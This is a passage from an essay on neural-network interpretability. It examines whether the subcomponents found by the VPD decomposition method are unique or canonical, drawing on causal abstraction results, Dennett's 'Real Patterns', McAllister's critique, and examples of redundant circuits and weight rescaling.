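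This uniqueness fails when parts are redundant. Suppose an output appears whenever at least two of three parts are active. When all three are active, any two of them form a safe set, so there are three equally small explanations. If the output needs five of nine parts and all nine are active, there are 126. The stricter ablation test therefore narrows the choice but can't guarantee a single answer. One could apply it to the 85 circuits and count how many pass, which would be easy in a network this small.

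The counts don't carry over to VPD. Most of the 45,543 explanations come from interpreting neurons as logic gates, whereas VPD finds its subcomponents before anyone labels them. XOR also has only four distinct inputs apart from noise, and a language model's training data constrain an explanation much more. But Méloux and colleagues took the neurons and connections as given, while VPD also has to determine how to split each matrix. That adds candidates, and nobody can enumerate them in a language model.

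### Translations that fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more extreme kind of freedom. In causal abstraction, the framework they study, a network implements an algorithm if some map translates the network's hidden states into the algorithm's variables, and changing a variable through the map has the same effect on the output as it would in the algorithm. Researchers usually restrict the map to linear functions, but the definition doesn't require this.

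Sutter and colleagues prove that without the restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The most important is that different inputs always produce different hidden states. A sufficiently flexible map can then handle each state separately, like a lookup table, and give it whatever role the algorithm requires.

They also trained such maps on language models from the Pythia family. The task was to predict which of two people in a sentence receives something, and the algorithm used the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm perfectly matched even models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear map, it came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. The flexible map failed on test sentences with names that weren't in its training data.

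VPD has no map that translates hidden states, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The closest thing to one is the transformer that predicts causal importances, but the random and adversarial masks prevent it from having the detailed control that an unrestricted map has.

Still, the result shows how much the restrictions contribute to an explanation. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in their language-model experiment but say they can't formally justify the preference. VPD's restrictions also reflect an assumption about how networks work, but that assumption can turn out to be wrong for a given network. If no small set of subcomponents were enough on each input, the loss would stay high, whereas an unrestricted map can nearly always succeed.

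Networks with random weights would be a useful control for VPD too. An untrained language model probably makes much the same prediction for every input, so VPD might need almost no parts to reproduce its output. A fair control would need random weights large enough to make the predictions vary. If VPD's description of that network were as short as its description of a trained one, the parts it finds would be poor evidence of learned mechanisms.

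### Relative but not arbitrary

An intermediate position is that the parts may depend on the data, the ablated state and the coefficients, but the network determines them once we specify these choices. Similarly, a train passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but once we choose, the speed is determined. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of programming language can change a description length, but no comparable theorem limits the effect of the choices in the table.

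*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a philosophical basis for this position. Dennett asks in what sense beliefs are real and starts with a simpler case, an image of 900 dots that form black and white bars with some noise. Sending the image dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit-by-bit one, even if nobody can find that description.

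If nine of the dots are wrong, we can describe the bars and list the exceptions at about 10 bits each, for roughly 90 bits plus the description of the bars. If 225 dots are wrong, the list takes 2,250 bits, which is more than sending every dot would take. A more efficient code for the exceptions needs only about 730 bits, so even with a description of the bars added, the total is less than sending every dot. The bars are therefore still real by Dennett's test, but someone who knew only the first code would conclude that there was no pattern.

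Dennett also considers giving each image a name and sending only the name. This saves nothing, because a general system needs a name for every possible image, and those names take 900 bits too. For the same reason, counting the dictionary as part of the description length ruled out the SAE that just lists its data.

Any description shorter than the 900 bits describes a real pattern, so two different descriptions of the same data can both describe real patterns. Dennett adds that creatures with other senses or interests might readily notice patterns that we miss, and that these patterns would have been there all along. On this view, two groupings of VPD's subcomponents could both be real if both shorten the description, even if they come from different values of $\alpha$. Dennett's test therefore supports the claim that the parts are real but not that they are canonical, since a canonical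 decomposition must be unique.

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, objects that this kind of view can't separate real patterns from spurious ones. Any data $E$ can be written as a pattern plus a remainder:

$$E=A+R_A=B+R_B=\dots$$

Data can be split into a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways. In measurements of sea level, for example, oceanographers find a smooth bulge at the equator caused by the Earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys caused by uneven gravity, and smaller variations caused by tides, currents and wind. Each of these patterns leaves a different remainder. McAllister argues that no available criterion, including economy of description, separates patterns that correspond to something in the world from those that don't, so if any pattern is real, all of them must be.

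VPD splits a weight matrix in the same way, into subcomponents and a remainder. We can write $W=A+(W-A)$ for any matrix $A$, but we can also test the split by deleting $W-A$ and running the network again. For most choices of $A$, the output will be wrong. We can't stop the Earth's rotation and measure the sea again, so McAllister's argument is stronger for observed data than for a network we can experiment on. McAllister is still right that one set of data can have several good splits, and the same may be true of a network at different levels of detail.

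Physics has a similar problem, because it describes the same matter as particles at one scale and as a continuous substance at another. Wallace (2024) argues in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* that Dennett's idea explains only part of how such descriptions fit together.

Another reply to McAllister is to treat how real a pattern is as a matter of degree. According to the Santa Fe Institute, the philosopher Millhouse argues that a pattern is less likely to be real the more complex an interpretation it requires. Sutter and colleagues' results fit this view well, since a linear map was nearly enough to match the algorithm to the trained model, but matching it to a random model took a complicated map. The view would also be a reason to prefer a decomposition whose causal importances a simple function can predict. VPD's function is far from simple, but a researcher can check its predictions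 by ablation without understanding how it makes them.

### One best answer or several

The middle position works only if the stated choices leave one answer, or several that differ in harmless ways. The five-feature network seems to have one answer, its five columns, and reordering them changes nothing important.

The identity matrix has infinitely many equally good decompositions when its inputs point in all directions, but they are equivalent because a rotation turns one into another. We can report the sum of the components as the network's part and treat their individual directions as a convention, like the choice of axes for a circle.

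Two groupings can also have the same description length when no rotation or relabelling turns one into the other. This happens at about $\alpha=9.5$ in the earlier example, where part A could join either B or C. Any small change in $\alpha$ breaks the tie by making one grouping's description shorter.

The tie between three redundant votes is harder to break. If the parts are otherwise alike, every pair has the same penalty whatever the coefficients, so calling one pair the explanation would be arbitrary even after we had stated every choice. It would be more accurate to report that the network needs any two of the three, but VPD gives each subcomponent its own importance and cannot express this.

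Exact ties in the loss may be rare in a large network, but near-ties between unrelated decompositions are just as hard to resolve, because training doesn't reach the exact minimum. If there are many near-ties, the random seed selects the parts, and the middle position fails. The low similarity between VPD's decompositions from different seeds is compatible with this, but also with the seeds giving equivalent answers or with incomplete training.

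Unrelated explanations of the same network might still be acceptable. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. One could likewise accept any explanation of a network that helps to predict and control it. That is a sensible standard for engineering, but adopting it means giving up the claim that the parts are canonical.

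### Parts of the weights or of the function

Different weights can compute the same function, so we also have to decide what the parts are parts of. An earlier example computed the absolute value of $x$ with two neurons. A network with a connection that bypasses the neuron can do it differently:

$$|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\qquad\text{or}\qquad |x|=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-x.$$

In the first network, every non-zero input needs one of the two terms. In the second, negative inputs need only the term $-x$, while positive inputs need both. A method that returned the same parts for both networks would describe the function but not how each network computes it, so the parts have to belong to a network's weights if we want to know how it works.

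A network's own mechanisms shouldn't depend on every detail of its weights. If we double the weights into a ReLU neuron and halve the weights out of it, we can rescale the subcomponents in the same way. Every combination of masks then gives the same output as before, so the ablation losses and the penalties on importance and frequency don't change. Only VPD's penalty on the remainder changes, because it depends on the size of the weights. Apart from that, the difference between the two decompositions is as harmless as a different ordering of the same parts.

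The architecture causes a harder problem, because the possible ablations depend on how developers arranged the weights. An attention head multiplies its input by a value matrix, averages the results over positions and then multiplies by an output matrix. No nonlinear function acts on the values between the two matrices, so developers could replace the matrices with their product without changing the head's output for any input.

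VPD would then split one matrix instead of two, so a computation that used one subcomponent in each matrix could now use a single subcomponent. As with functions spread over several layers, grouping wouldn't remove this difference, even though it comes only from how somebody chose to store the weights.
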